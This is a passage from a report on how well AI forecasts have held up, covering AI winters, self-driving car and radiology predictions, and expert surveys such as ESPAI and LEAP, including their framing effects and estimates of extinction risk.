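| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Groups of forecasters gave different dates for general AI, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. People trying to build it gave the earliest dates. They may know more, or they may have chosen the work because they were already optimistic. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

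The sample is a problem. Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts from an edited version of the database and found that about 70% came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Only three of the 65 dated from 1971 to 1992, a period covering most of both supposed winters. Armstrong and Sotala's method also gives a whole poll the same weight as one person's guess.

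Ordinary researchers in 1972 were more cautious about AI than the famous quotations suggest. A poll that year asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said it would take more than 50. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints the results as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. The largest group expected human-level AI after 2022, which now looks like the best answer. A forecaster who knows only the famous quotations will think the whole field was wildly optimistic.

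Forecasters' habit of saying "twenty years" is also weak evidence against any particular forecast. A twenty-year forecast made in 2012 could still come true by 2032, even though the same forecast made in 1960 was wrong.

### The winters as a reference class

There have been too few AI winters to make a good reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster treats as similar to the present one. A common way to estimate a chance from a few cases is to add two imaginary ones, one where the event happened and one where it didn't. If AI had two booms and both ended in a winter, the chance that the next boom does the same is 3 in 4. If Haigh is right that the first boom didn't end in a winter, the chance is 2 in 4. He also names four other areas of computing, including graphics and databases, where over-optimistic forecasts from the same period eventually came true. Counting those as booms without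 winters makes the record one winter in six booms, and the chance 2 in 8. The estimate ranges from 25% to 75% depending only on which cases the forecaster counts.

The first of these counts comes to mind most easily because people remember the winters for their failures, but it leaves out how many of the failed promises came true later. Computers now play chess better than any person, translate, transcribe speech and prove new theorems. The optimists were wrong about when these promises would come true, but critics who treated the delay as proof of impossibility made the larger mistake. The ratios in the first table, about 2 to 4, come from a handful of famous forecasts, so they are too selective to use for correcting today's dates.

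Early AI depended on a few government agencies, so one law or hostile report could do great damage. Now hundreds of millions of people use AI and private companies pay for most of the work, but a crash remains possible. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, with paying customers such as DEC and DuPont, and the boom still ended. Another winter could follow if today's companies fail to persuade customers that AI is worth what it costs to run and supervise.

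Many early AI methods failed on computers too small to test them properly. Researchers can now run neural networks with billions of connections, so those failures are weak evidence of what the same ideas can do today. Claims that progress has plateaued need evidence from current systems.

AI capabilities might keep improving even if a winter came. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in the middle of what Haigh calls a two-decade slump, and researchers kept developing neural networks under other names, such as machine learning and pattern recognition. A forecaster who expects funding to collapse has good reason to predict that dangerous capabilities will arrive later, but much weaker reason to predict that they will never arrive.

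## Self-driving cars and radiology: promised dates and actual ones

Self-driving cars are a better test of how far forecasts miss than the AI winters, for which we have only a handful of famous quotations, because from 2012 onwards companies attached dates to their promises, and most of those dates have now passed.

### One remark, three forecasts

At Google's headquarters on 25 September 2012, the governor of California signed a law on self-driving cars. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said he was reluctant to "overpromise", then told the audience they could count on one hand the years until "ordinary people can experience this", according to the news story *Google Is Known for Setting Ambitious Targets for Itself*.

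Reporters gave different accounts of Google's forecast. MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012) reported that Brin predicted the cars would be commercially available within a decade. Naughton (2012), in *Google’s self-guided car isn’t just about automobiles*, wrote that Google intended to bring them to market in five years.

The three versions of the forecast score very differently. Waymo, as Google's project is now called, opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, eight years after the speech. The waiting-time ratio (actual wait divided by predicted wait) is 8/5, or 1.6, for Brin's own words. For "within a decade" it is 0.8, so that forecast was slightly too cautious. If "to market" means a car that people can buy, the wait has already lasted over 14 years and has not ended, so the ratio is at least 2.8.

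### The promises and what came of them

In the table, a promise for a given year counts as due at the end of that year. A ratio marked "at least" means the event had not happened by December 2026.

| Forecaster | Made | Promise | Due | Position on the due date | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, Google | September 2012 | Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Chosen Phoenix residents rode with an employee at the wheel | 1.6 |
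| Nissan | August 2013 | Self-driving technology in several models | 2020 | Nissan sold driver assistance only | At least 1.8 |
| Chris Urmson, Google | October 2015 | A self-driving car people can buy | 2019 | None on sale | At least 2.8 |
| Ford | August 2016 | A high-volume car with no steering wheel, in a ride service | 2021 | Tests with safety drivers | At least 1.9 |
| Lyft | September 2016 | Self-driving cars give most Lyft rides | 2021 | Almost none did | At least 2.0 |
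| General Motors | November 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Launch postponed | At least 4.3 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | 2020 | None | At least 4.5 |
| AI researchers, median | 2016 | AI drives a truck better than people do | 2027 | Not yet due | About 0.8, if one route counts |

Every company in the table promised too early a date, and for most of them the ratio is still growing. But these promises became famous because they failed, and the table leaves out companies that didn't announce dates. Some of the promises were also less firm than they look. Fortune (2015) reported that Urmson, who ran Google's project, indicated a four-year horizon, but he actually said his goal was for his 12-year-old son not to need a driving licence.

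According to the same article, most car executives thought a commercial self-driving car was a decade or more away. They were too pessimistic if a robotaxi counts, since one arrived five years later, but they have been right so far if only a car for sale counts. Yet within a year of the article, Ford was promising a car without a steering wheel by 2021. The technology had not changed enough to cut the wait in half, but Ford's competitors had made announcements of their own. When Musk promised a million robotaxis, Tesla's staged 2016 video was still on its website.

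The last row comes from the 2016 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts runs. Its respondents had no product to sell and gave a later date. *AI Perception vs. Reality* criticizes social scientists for planning for displaced truck drivers on the basis of "wildly optimistic" predictions, and says that no self-driving trucks appeared in the predicted time. In 2025, the year that report came out, the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver. Driving one route in Texas is far from driving better than people in general, but the researchers' forecast of 2027 no longer looks unreasonable.

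### Why the dates slipped

Ordinary driving is much easier to automate than the situations that come up once in a million miles. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' subsidiary. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath. Pulling over is usually the right thing to do after a crash. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across the city, and Waymo suspended its service there. Events like these don't appear in demonstration films or in the first few hundred thousand test miles, so early progress looks faster than it is.

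Proving safety takes even longer. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research institute RAND, calculated how far a self-driving fleet would have to drive to show that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. Americans then suffered about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. The chance that a fleet with the same death rate drives N miles without a death is e^(−rN), where r is the death rate per mile. That chance falls to 5% when rN is about 3. Dividing 3 by 1.09 per 100 million shows that the fleet must drive roughly 275 million miles without a death to give 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

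Google's cars had driven around two million miles by then. Waymo passed 300 million driverless miles only in October 2026, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026). Even that distance doesn't settle the matter, because the calculation assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stationary cars, one of them an empty Waymo, and a man died. Nobody would blame the Waymo, but a simple count of deaths in crashes involving Waymos would include his. Collisions of every kind are common enough that their rate can be measured sooner. Waymo reported 201 in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters on record, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

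Regulation explains the order in which cities got robotaxis better than it explains the years of delay, which companies often blamed on regulators. In California, companies needed separate permits to test without a driver and to charge passengers, and Waymo couldn't sell driverless rides around the clock in San Francisco until August 2023. Arizona imposed very few conditions, yet by 2020 only Waymo was carrying the public there without a driver.

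Most of the competitors dropped out because of cost. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the division of Google's parent company, Alphabet, that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. The division includes other ventures, so the loss isn't all Waymo's, but it was up from $1.43 billion a year earlier, when the robotaxi business was smaller.

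The forecasts also blurred the difference between driving in one place and driving anywhere. Waymo operates inside areas that it has mapped in detail, and it expands by adding more of them. In late October 2026 it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Its total coverage is roughly 3,900 square kilometres, or about 0.04% of American land, based on the city-by-city figures in Herger (2026), *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*. The share of Americans who live in those areas is far larger than 0.04%. But a car that someone can buy has to cope with the rest of the country too, and success in a first city gives little idea of when cars will be able to do that.

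### The closures of 2022 to 2024

By 2022 investors had lost patience. That October, Bloomberg Businessweek ran the headline "Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere". Three weeks later Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which was supposed to deliver the self-driving cars Ford had promised for 2021, and Ford's chief executive said that profitable self-driving cars at scale were a long way off. A year later, California suspended Cruise's permits over the pedestrian accident. Apple dropped its car project in February 2024, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December, after spending more than $10 billion.

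When the Bloomberg headline appeared, Waymo had been selling rides in cars with no driver for two years. The headline was counter-hype, since a reader of these stories could reasonably have concluded that robotaxis were at least a decade off. Ford's own statement, about profit and scale, was more careful, and events have supported it so far.

The closures were good evidence about the companies that closed and the cost of competing, but much weaker evidence about the technology. General Motors, for example, attributed its exit to the time and money needed to expand and to "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market". It left partly because someone else was succeeding, but a forecaster who counted closures would have recorded its exit as another failure of self-driving cars.

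### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo's public service gave about 10,000 rides a week in August 2023. Sacra, an investment research site, puts the figure at around 200,000 in early 2025, 450,000 in December 2025 and more than 500,000 in early November 2026, with about 4,000 vehicles. Weekly rides grew fiftyfold in a little over three years, but nearly all of the growth came before 2026.

The figures from California's regulator, which Hubbard analyses, are the best check on Waymo's own, and they show the same slowdown. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, about 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than in September 2025 but only about 8% above the April peak. Between April and September, Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, and weekly rides fell.

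In the third quarter Waymo's Californian mileage rose 18% while its rides fell 3%, because 47.9% of the miles had no passenger aboard. Anyone who tracked miles instead of rides would have missed the fall. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing cars for new areas. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) led with the miles. Human help also grows with distance. Staff assisted cars remotely 161,824 times in the quarter, about four times for every hundred rides, so "driverless" cars still involve people.

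Herger asks in a headline whether Waymo gives four million trips a month. The fleet sizes he lists make that very unlikely. Roughly 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles provided the Californian rides, about 24 per car per day. For the total to reach four million, the 1,500 or so cars elsewhere would have had to provide about 55 each per day. Half a million trips a week, or a little over two million a month, fits the other figures much better.

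Waymo has taken a noticeable share of the market in the cities where it is established. The data firm YipitData estimates that robotaxis account for 15% of spending on ride bookings in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, according to a report on the Russian site iXBT (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*).

Waymo still expands more slowly than it plans. In February 2026 it was operating in six metropolitan areas and said new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities during the year. By the end of October it was in 15 American cities. In March 2018 the company said it would add up to 20,000 electric Jaguars to its fleet over the next few years. It now intends to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). If it succeeds, it will reach that number nearly ten years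 after first announcing it.

Today's forecasts need the same scrutiny. In 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. The share would have to double about once a year to reach that level. Waymo's weekly rides have doubled roughly every 16 months since early 2025, and growth has been much slower in 2026. A fleet five times as large would bring the forecast back within reach if there were enough passengers for the new cars.

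### "Stop training radiologists"

In autumn 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. His forecast was about capability, but his advice assumed that hospitals would stop needing radiologists at about the time deep learning surpassed them.

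The capability forecast did fairly well on narrow tasks. In January 2020, a little over three years after Hinton spoke, Google researchers published a system that outperformed all six radiologists it was compared with on past mammograms. A Swedish trial of 80,000 women reported in 2023 that AI support cut the reading work in breast screening by 44% without missing more cancers, though radiologists remained in charge. By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology, according to Deena Mousa in the magazine Works in Progress. Most are designed to detect only one or a few conditions, not to read every scan a hospital produces.

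Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists turned out badly. Demand for radiologists has risen by 26% in the ten years since, and nearly all of them use AI every day, according to Dans (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists*. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, also employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, and training programmes offered a record number of places. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, note that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technicians. Technicians run the scanners and don't interpret the images, so the shortage is weak evidence about whether AI can interpret them, but it does suggest that hospitals want more scans.

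A study that Mousa cites helps to explain why demand grew. It found that radiologists at three hospitals spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising scans, talking to patients and other doctors, and teaching. If AI halved the reading time, each radiologist would save 18% of the working day and could handle 22% more scans. If faster reading and an ageing population then led doctors to order 54% more scans, the hospital would need 26% more radiologists than before, even though the AI worked as promised.

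Following Hinton's advice would have worsened the US shortage of radiologists. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, and roughly a thousand start each year. If programmes had stopped admitting trainees in 2016, the supply of new specialists would have ended in 2021, and the country would now have some 5,000 fewer radiologists in a profession of under 40,000.

Hinton conceded part of this in an email to The New York Times in May 2025. He said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. People now cite this as a broader concession than it was. The summary of *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) says Hinton admitted that his job predictions were wrong, and adds that AI boosts productivity without eliminating jobs. Evidence from radiology alone can't establish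 that for other professions.

In a September 2026 interview reported by 快科技's *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (2026), Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, used the radiology forecast to attack Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Huang said Hinton had predicted that AI would completely replace radiologists within five years, which is a stronger claim than the one Hinton made about scans. Huang also said that AI can now analyse images better than people, which concedes most of Hinton's forecast about what AI would be able to do.

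Hinton's missed prediction is a fair reason to trust his sense of timing less, especially about how institutions will respond, but it doesn't show whether 10% is too high. Huang's stronger objection was that the number isn't based on any model or peer-reviewed research. Hinton had said much the same, calling 10% a not unreasonable estimate while admitting that nobody knows how to make a good one.

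### Did capability arrive on time in both cases?

In both cases the ability to do the task arrived much closer to its forecast date than wide use did. Brin forecast self-driving cars within five years. Five years and a few weeks later, in November 2017, Waymo announced that its cars were driving on public roads near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat, so the ratio of actual to forecast time was 1.0. The ratio for public rides was 1.6, and for Lyft's forecast that most of its rides would be driverless, it is 2.0 and rising. For Hinton's five-year forecast, the ratio is 0.6 for beating radiologists at reading mammograms and at least 2.0 for making radiologists unnecessary.

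However, this pattern depends partly on how "capability" is defined. The capabilities that arrived on time were driving in a few suburbs of one sunny city and reading one kind of X-ray. If "capability" means driving anywhere a person can, or reading any scan, then it was late too, and some of what looks like slow adoption is unfinished technology. Forecasters can always make a capability forecast look good by choosing an easy enough version of it after the event, so they have to define the capability when they make the forecast.

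The reasons for the delay also differ. Robotaxis replace the driver completely wherever they run, but companies still need to expand to more places, add more cars and gather more proof of safety. Radiology tools spread quickly but never replaced the doctor, because reading images was only about a third of the job. A forecaster who uses either delay to predict another needs to know which reason applies. The robotaxi delay is a poor guide to cyberattacks, since attackers need no permits or proof of safety. The radiology delay is more useful for biological weapons, where answering questions is also only part of the work.

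## What expert surveys measure and what moves them

In 2016, AI researchers gave a later date for self-driving trucks than car companies gave for self-driving cars, and the researchers' forecast has held up better so far. Most of the researchers had no product to promote, which is one reason forecasters value expert surveys. Another is that a survey team can ask thousands of people the same question every few years and track how the answers change. But the answers also depend on who replies, how the question is worded and the mood of the time.

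### Who answers ESPAI, and how

The best-known survey is ESPAI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads it, caught the mistake in Armstrong and Sotala's figures. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and found working email addresses for 18,459. Using publication records meant that AI Impacts didn't have to judge who counted as an expert, and that people couldn't join through a link on social media. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". To test whether payment would raise the response rate, AI Impacts offered $50 to one random group of about a thousand people and nothing to another. The group offered money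 replied much more often, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone and sent several reminders. In total, 2,778 people took part, or 15% of those with working addresses.

Each person saw only a random selection of the questions. This kept the survey short and let the team word the same question differently for different people.

To forecast a date, respondents gave three probabilities paired with three years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. That year may not match anyone's forecast. If half the respondents were certain something would happen by 2033 and the other half were certain it never would, the average would reach 50% in 2033. The format also confused some people. Of 2,752 respondents, 206 gave at least one answer in which the chance that a milestone had already happened fell as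 the years went by, which is impossible.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The team asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. It told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption. In 2023, the average forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for every task, but only in 2116 for every occupation.

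Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. It was also later in both earlier rounds.

| Round | Respondents | Every task (50% chance) | Every occupation (50% chance) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
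| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

This looks like a framing effect, in which a change of wording that should make no difference changes the answers. An earlier version of Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggests several causes. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, people gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about automating surgery may make full automation seem far away. Some respondents may also have taken "automation of labor" to mean that employers had replaced their workers, despite being told otherwise. In that case, 2047 is a capability forecast and 2116 is closer to a deployment forecast, and a long gap between them would be unsurprising given the history of robotaxis and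 radiology. Nobody knows how much each cause contributed.

A smaller change of wording also moved the date. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of machines doing every task to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of this happening within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Respondents were assigned to the groups at random, so a difference that large must come almost entirely from the format. The published date of 2047 combines 2040 and 2057 with equal weight, because nobody knows which format is more accurate.

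In the 2023 survey, experts expected AI to outperform humans at everything by 2047, but not to be able to do all human jobs until 2116. Quoting either figure alone is accurate but overstates what the survey supports. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the data, combining the two questions into one forecast and showing how widely individual answers vary. That is a better summary, though averaging two contradictory answers doesn't reveal which one people believe.

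### Does the survey exaggerate the danger?

In January 2024 newspapers reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure was the median answer to a broader question, about the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible threat to human survival. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He complained that many were written from a doomer's perspective, and that for some, respondents had to assume that machines better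 than people at every task would one day exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions left out how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected busy senior researchers would do the same, and noted that the team hadn't invited authors from the main conferences on AI ethics.

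Dietterich is right about one question, which asks how good or bad the long-run effects of such machines would be, because any answer to it assumes that the machines will exist. Someone who gives an 80% chance that they will ever exist, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if they do, gives a 4% chance overall. But the direct questions about extinction don't contain that assumption, and their medians were no lower. On Mitchell's point, Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers. The funding is a fair reason to look closely at the choice of questions, because a sympathetic team could bias a survey there without noticing. The team preregistered its analysis plan and published the questions and anonymised answers, so critics can check the rest.

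The most serious criticism is non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. If worried researchers were much keener to reply, the 5% would reflect their views rather than the field's. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an idea of how large this error can be. It reports answers to a nearly identical question from people who had chosen to attend a Harvard University event about the dangers of AI. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The wording and date also differed slightly from ESPAI's, but most of the tenfold gap probably comes from who was surveyed.

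AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that worry about AI risk couldn't have determined who took part in ESPAI, because the invitation never mentioned risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only 10% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs. The best evidence is that the median was also 5% among people who had thought about those effects "a little" or "very little", for whom the subject had at most come up in conversation a few times. People are unlikely to fill in a survey because of a topic they have hardly considered, so those with a strong prior worry about AI can't be producing the result.

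The 2023 respondents don't look like doomers in other ways either. Fifty-five percent said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

### What the reply leaves open

AI Impacts shows that activists don't drive the survey's median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, but milder selection bias could still shift it. In the 2023 round, 58% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance. If those people were 1.5 times as likely to reply as everyone else, the odds among all the invited researchers would be 38.7 to 42 instead of 58 to 42. The share would then be 48%, and the true median would be a little under 5%. A factor of 1.5 is plausible. A commenter in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the results, points out that response rates differed by about that much between some groups, such as academics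 and people in industry.

Differences in response rates could also have made the survey understate risk. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely to reply as the average recipient, and those who did reply gave higher risk estimates and earlier dates. Women replied at 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited.

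Even if every researcher who didn't reply would have answered below 5%, nearly 1,600 published AI researchers still answered 5% or more. That disproves the claim, common before these surveys, that nobody who works on AI is worried about it, but it doesn't show what the typical researcher thinks.

It is harder to know what people mean by 5%. Respondents who had hardly considered the subject gave similar answers, which is reassuring about bias but also suggests that the answers reflect little knowledge, because a number someone produces on the spot is weak evidence about the world. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully, and he is probably right.

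The answers also break the rules of probability. AI Impacts asked some respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's failure to control advanced AI. That can't be more likely than those outcomes from AI in general, yet the median answer was 10%, against 5% for the broader question. Different people answered the two questions, but random groups of several hundred should not differ in that direction. Naming a cause seems to make the disaster easier to imagine.

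Small probabilities are especially sensitive to the form of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute found this in research for its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. College graduates gave a median chance of human extinction by 2100 of 5% when asked for a percentage. When asked for "1 in X" and shown examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller. Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers might be similarly affected, though people who work with numbers should be less vulnerable. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher figures. This is weak reassurance, because people who are already worried are more likely to spend time thinking about the risk.

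Other surveys give lower numbers. A 2019 survey of authors at two of the same conferences asked the same question about long-run effects, and the median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 2%, compared with 5% in ESPAI's 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. In the XPT, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, although that question had a deadline and didn't count disempowerment. A forecaster can fairly describe expert opinion as "a few per cent", but has no basis for distinguishing 2% from 5%.

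A survey can also produce a calmer headline by asking a different question. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answered that her University College London team's survey of more than 4,000 researchers "suggests not". One of its questions asked what single thing worried them most. A person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here. ESPAI's respondents answered similarly when asked about eleven worrying scenarios. False information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, while a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked in the lower half. The two surveys therefore disagree much less than their headlines suggest. AI Impacts adds that the London team's response rate was 4%, so non-response is a bigger worry there than in ESPAI.

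### Thirteen years in fourteen months

Surveyed experts' forecast date for machines doing every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved by thirteen years, from 2060 to 2047, between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI all came out between those last two surveys. Respondents may have corrected their forecasts because they had seen what the new models could do, or they may have been influenced by public excitement.

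A change in who took part doesn't explain the shift. AI Impacts added four venues in 2023, but respondents from the original two gave much the same answers as the rest. The shift was also too regular to be chance. The expected wait for machines to do every task fell from 38 years to 24, and the expected wait for them to do every occupation fell from 142 years to 93, both drops of a little over a third. The two wordings produce very different dates but similar proportional changes, so a shift between rounds of the same survey is better evidence than any single date in it.

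The public was both excited and fearful about AI in 2023, but respondents' average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The share giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, while the median stayed at 5%. If respondents had simply absorbed the public mood, their estimates of disaster should have risen, so general alarm doesn't explain the change in their forecast dates.

Other answers leave more room for the possibility that respondents were influenced by a general mood. The team also asked whether progress in the respondent's own area of AI had been faster in the first or second half of their time there. The share choosing the second half was 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023, a small change compared with the thirteen-year shift in the forecast. People apparently became more optimistic about AI in general without seeing much difference in their own work. That would be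 reasonable if they worked on something other than language models and had just seen what language models could do, but a spreading mood could produce the same pattern. Forecasts for the 32 more specific tasks that appeared in both rounds moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later.

Outcomes are the better test, and the most dramatic ones so far are in mathematics. In 2023 respondents expected only six of the 39 listed tasks to take more than ten years. Two of these were proving theorems good enough for the top mathematical journals and solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that in the December 2024 round the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054. AI appears to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on fluid flow in September 2026, though formal validation could take years, and it had solved hundreds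 of other open problems by early October. The table treats the September solution as correct.

| Asked in | Milestone | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Waiting-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Theorems publishable in top journals | 22 years | At most 3 years | At most 0.14 |
| October 2023 | A problem of the Millennium Prize kind | 27 years | 2.9 years | 0.11 |
| December 2024 | A problem of the Millennium Prize kind | About 29 years | 1.8 years | 0.06 |

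Respondents had also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could do either kind of mathematics, but AI did the mathematics before the date they had forecast for the novel.

These ratios are very low, but they don't represent the whole survey because they leave out milestones that haven't arrived yet. Some of the 2016 forecasts were probably too early, since 15 of the 18 tasks from that year's survey had later forecast dates by 2022 and 2023. Still, a group whose forecasts were about right would rarely see two of its six most distant milestones arrive within three years.

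In mathematics, at least, researchers' forecasts in 2023 were far too cautious. A year later, after Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the forecast date for solving a famous open problem had moved later, from about 2050 to about 2054, if the team calculated both dates in the same way. Hype spreading among researchers would have moved the date earlier, and so would greater accuracy. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* nonetheless sums up the 2024 round as "sooner than we thought". The same page calls that round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 round had 1,200 more respondents.

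The overall forecast of 2047 can't be checked yet, and success in mathematics doesn't show that machines will soon be able to wire a house, another task that respondents put more than ten years away. The evidence favours correction as the main cause of the thirteen-year shift, though contagion may have affected answers to the broad questions, where respondents had the least evidence.

### A question that asked for something else

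Survey teams can misread their own questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its LEAP survey. In November 2025 the Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, rather than "moderate" or "slow" progress. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the Institute had not asked the experts how likely each scenario was. It had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The answers are therefore forecasts of vote shares, which can differ from probabilities. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90%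 sure that the candidate will win.

Even experts who reason perfectly can turn the same belief into different answers, depending on how they interpret the question. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and thinks 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 10% would choose it if it didn't. If the expert reports the average share to expect, the answer is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. If the expert reports the single most likely share, the answer is 10%. If the expert thinks the question asks for the probability of rapid progress, the answer is 20%.

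The Institute asked this odd question so that it could score the forecasts. In 2030 anyone will be able to count the panel's votes, but nobody will be able to say objectively whether progress was "rapid". After some argument, the Institute accepted that its description of the results was wrong. By 2 December, twelve days after the post raised this point, it had changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute's announcement, now uses the corrected wording. The correction was quick and honest, but it fixes only the description. At least one respondent said he had misread the question, and nobody can tell how many others did.

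The post also criticised the choice of scenarios. In the slowest one, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less had no lower option, and seeing three ambitious scenarios may have shaped their idea of normal progress. A co-author of the report replied that "slow" covers anything closer to that scenario than to the others, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true. The critic was right that the design could push answers upward, and the Institute hadn't tested another version to find out whether it did. But the software part of the slow scenario soon looked less ambitious. By April 2026 AI was succeeding 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person three hours, a level that Todd says most of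 the panel expected only at the end of the year.

The scenario question was one of 18, and most of the others have outcomes that anyone can look up. Experts disagreed substantially on those questions, which a median alone would not show. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of LEAP's experts in 2025 gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less.

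### The researcher survey of autumn 2026

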